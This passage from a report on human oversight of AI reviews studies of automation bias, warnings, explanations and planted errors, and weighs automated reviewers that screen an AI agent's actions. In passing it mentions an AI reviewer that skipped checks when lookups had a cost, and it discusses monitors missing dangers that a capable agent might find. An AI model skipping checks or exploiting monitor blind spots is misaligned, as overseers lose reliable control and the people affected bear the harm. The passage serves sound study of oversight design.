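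In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image on which the AI was wrong:

| Experiment | Participants | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
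|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | 198 online | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 243 online | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings in the first two experiments made people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on images where the AI was right. But this task made it easy to be selective. In the third experiment, people without AI got 96% of the tricky images right, so a participant who ignored the AI completely would have lost almost no accuracy. A warning could do more harm where people need the advice.

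The general warning also cut errors by less in Experiment 3 (3 percentage points) than in Experiment 2 (about 13), though this difference is well within chance. Across the pooled participants of both experiments, it cut errors by about 8 points. Even with the warning, people in Experiment 3 made eight times as many errors on these images as people who had no AI.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still helped after the AI was gone. Unwarned participants then did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly when compared directly, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

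The most troubling result for Article 14 is that people could know the AI made errors and follow them anyway. More than 80% of the participants who used the AI in Experiment 3 said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still misjudged about a third of the images affected by the AI's mistakes. In Experiment 1, the group that received no information estimated the error rate most accurately but made the most errors. A provider could therefore fully meet a duty to keep reviewers aware and leave most of the overreliance in place.

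### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can't simply copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people making choices about nutrition. They compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs meant to make people think: deciding first, waiting for the advice, and asking for it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The main result does not show how much deciding first contributed, because it combines all three designs.

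Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the timing of advice in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer instead of seeing it immediately. They asked on about a quarter of the pairs and were about as accurate overall as when they always saw it.

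In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the faces. They seemed to ask when they already doubted the AI, and then agreed with it less. This made them less accurate when the AI was right. They were somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance.

The third experiment had 86 participants and came closest to a second-opinion procedure. People decided alone, and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their decision. The table compares their final decisions with those made when the AI's answer was visible from the start:

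| | Advice visible from the start | Decide first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Final decision wrong although the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final decision wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

The last two rows are calculated from the shares of all decisions that Kokje and colleagues report. The overall difference could be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. Deciding first led people to make better use of correct advice but also to accept more of the AI's errors.

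Kokje and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, they count overreliance only where people saw the wrong advice. But on about 26% of the AI's errors, people had already made the same mistake by themselves, so the program showed them nothing and they had no reason to look again. On another 12%, they started with the right answer and gave it up, which has the same effect on someone turned away at a border.

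The problem may come from staying silent when the person and the AI agree, rather than from having the person decide first. An organisation could ask for a second look at a random sample of agreements, though this study didn't test that. Each participant also saw only about three wrong predictions per condition, and none checked identities for a living.

### Explanations and information about weaknesses

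An explanation could help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but it can also make a bad answer more convincing. In the 2026 paper *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All received AI advice, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced it. The model was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes.

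People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent switched more often to both its right and its wrong answers, with almost equally strong associations (0.174 and 0.173). So explanations did not seem to make people more selective about which answers they accepted.

Matschak and colleagues' analysis suggests why. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed fewer wrong answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with following more wrong answers. These are correlations between survey answers and behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI, so people inclined to follow the AI may have rated it more favourably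 on everything.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions or reducing automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They recommend explanations that get people to verify the answer themselves. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

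Telling people where an AI is likely to fail is more useful than explaining each answer, provided the information is right. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone and four had an AI that was right 80% of the time:

| Help | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
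| The AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| The AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Both also did slightly better than the AI, which is rare in these experiments. They followed more of the AI's correct advice than people who saw only its answer.

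The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that its figures made it look unsure on four and confident on the other four. People with the extra information followed fewer of the unsure mistakes and more of the confident ones than people without it. The benefit therefore depends on how many of its errors an AI flags as doubtful. If developers fix those errors, a larger share of the remaining ones will be confident, and the same display could start to do more harm than good. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which many reviewers never do.

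### Practising with a machine that fails

Pilots practise handling engine failures in a simulator because they may never experience one in flight. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried the same approach with an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. All 24 participants learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it fail during training.

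The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information people looked up before accepting a diagnosis. All the participants had been warned, but those who had also seen failures checked more. Most participants still didn't check everything they should have.

Someone who looks up the readings and finds that they support the diagnosis can still accept it, though checking takes time. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training also led fewer people to act on a wrong diagnosis, but those who did act on one had generally checked less. The failures shown in training also have to be realistic, because people who see an AI fail too often may come to underrate it, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did.

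### Planting known errors

Airports can keep testing luggage screeners after training ends. Software inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and notifies the screener afterwards that the image was fake. This lets supervisors measure how many threats each screener catches, which they couldn't do with real bombs because those are far too rare.

In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used four months of such data. Screeners caught fewer fake threats in longer shifts with many bags per minute, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes of those busy shifts.

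In a similar test of radiologists, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so much of the difference probably came from how rarely cancer appears in normal clinical work.

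This suggests that planted errors could also improve checking, if there are enough of them to make errors seem less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did help people find more rare targets afterward, even without feedback. The practice made them more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so it should also lead to more false alarms. For someone reviewing AI, a false alarm means rejecting or rechecking correct advice.

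The earlier cost model gives another reason why planted errors might work. In that model, a reviewer spends $2 on each check and bears only $100 of each $1,000 loss. If 1% of the outputs are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, each check saves her an average of only 50 cents, so she skips it. If errors are planted in another 2% of outputs, and catching each one is worth $200 to her through a bonus or her performance record, a check gains her an extra 0.5 × 2% × $200, or $2. The total gain of $2.50 is more than the $2 cost, so checking is worthwhile again.

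Planted errors are harder to use for checking AI output than for screening luggage. They have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Someone also has to make sure that a planted error never reaches a patient or a customer. Getting a good estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches also takes time. If a reviewer catches about half of the planted errors, 100 of them give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At two per working day, that takes ten weeks.

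In Anthropic's dangerous-command study, the planted error served only as a test, and most testers let it through. The obvious follow-up would be to plant similar but harmless errors in developers' ordinary work, tell them each time they miss one, and see whether they catch more after three months.

### How long the effects last

None of these trials of AI advice shows that a measure works for weeks or months. The experiments on warnings, face matching, explanations and AI confidence each lasted a single session. Participants spent about 14 minutes on the car-price task and about as long on most versions of the tissue task.

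Some effects could fade quickly. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who used the AI made more errors on the affected images in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, whether or not they had read the warning. A message shown at every login for a year may lose much more of its effect as people learn to click past it.

The airport and mammogram studies did last for months, but they used planted cases to measure performance and did not test whether planting them kept it high. The mammogram study added cancer cases slowly so that they would not become noticeably more common. Its 30% miss rate is therefore not evidence against planting more, but it does show that a few hidden tests alone don't keep experts alert.

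A sound trial would randomly assign some reviewers in an organisation to a measure such as a warning or an explanation, and others to their usual routine. It would record how often each group followed right advice and how often it followed wrong advice, for at least several months. Until someone runs such a trial, a company that adds a warning or an explanation to meet Article 14 has little basis for telling a regulator that its reviewers will still be checking the AI's advice a year later.

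### Leaving routine checks to an automated reviewer

If people can't stay alert through thousands of routine approvals, an organisation could have a second AI system check every output and pass only the doubtful or most serious ones to a person. Anthropic made this kind of change when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automated check.

The case for this arrangement rests on what people do well. The Pennsylvania screeners had a few cases a day and their own evidence about each one, and Claude Code's users reviewed plans much more critically than single commands. An automated reviewer also makes errors less rare in the cases that people see. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and compare two arrangements:

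| | A person checks every action | An automated reviewer checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the person sees | 10,000 | About 116 |
| Share of those that are dangerous | 0.2% | 14% |
| Share of those dangerous actions the person stops | 15% | 80% |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 17 | About 7 |

The table uses invented rates. It assumes that the automated reviewer flags 80% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones, and that a person with far fewer cases to check examines each much more carefully. Seven dangerous actions get through, four because the reviewer never flagged them and three because the person approved them. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would let only four through, but would also stop about 100 harmless actions.

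People improve decisions in this arrangement only if they are better than the AI at the cases they receive. Agarwal and colleagues forecast that, in fact-checking, sending uncertain statements to people would barely improve on letting a frontier model decide them all. People may be more useful where a decision depends on what an organisation wants or on facts the AI doesn't have, such as whether a customer has already agreed to a deletion.

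The arrangement may also be compatible with Article 14, which requires that people can monitor, override and stop a system, and requires a person to confirm each output only for remote biometric identification. But EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, so an employer could not simply let two AI systems reject job applicants on their own.

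The main objection is that people must then judge the reviewer, which raises the original problem again. The four dangerous actions it never flagged are among nearly 10,000 that it passed. To rule out a rate of dangerous actions above 0.1%, by the rule given earlier, an auditor would have to examine about 3,000 passed actions and find nothing wrong, or 6,000 if she recognises only half of the dangerous ones. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. Software can skip checks too, as the AI reviewer of financial statements did when its instructions put a cost on each lookup.

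Judging an AI reviewer is still easier than watching every action. A few specialists can do it at set times, and they can plant as many errors as they like because software, unlike a human reviewer, doesn't get tired or bored. If the reviewer catches all of 300 planted dangerous actions, the specialists can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar actions. They can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

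Most of the remaining risk comes from dangers unlike the planted ones. The specialists can plant only dangers they have thought of, and a more capable agent may find ways to cause harm that nobody has put in the test. Like the people who watched a reliable system's gauges, the specialists would also be supervising a machine that passes nearly every test. After two years of clean results, an organisation may cut the number of tests or the staff who read them, as Uber did when it cut its test crews from two people to one.
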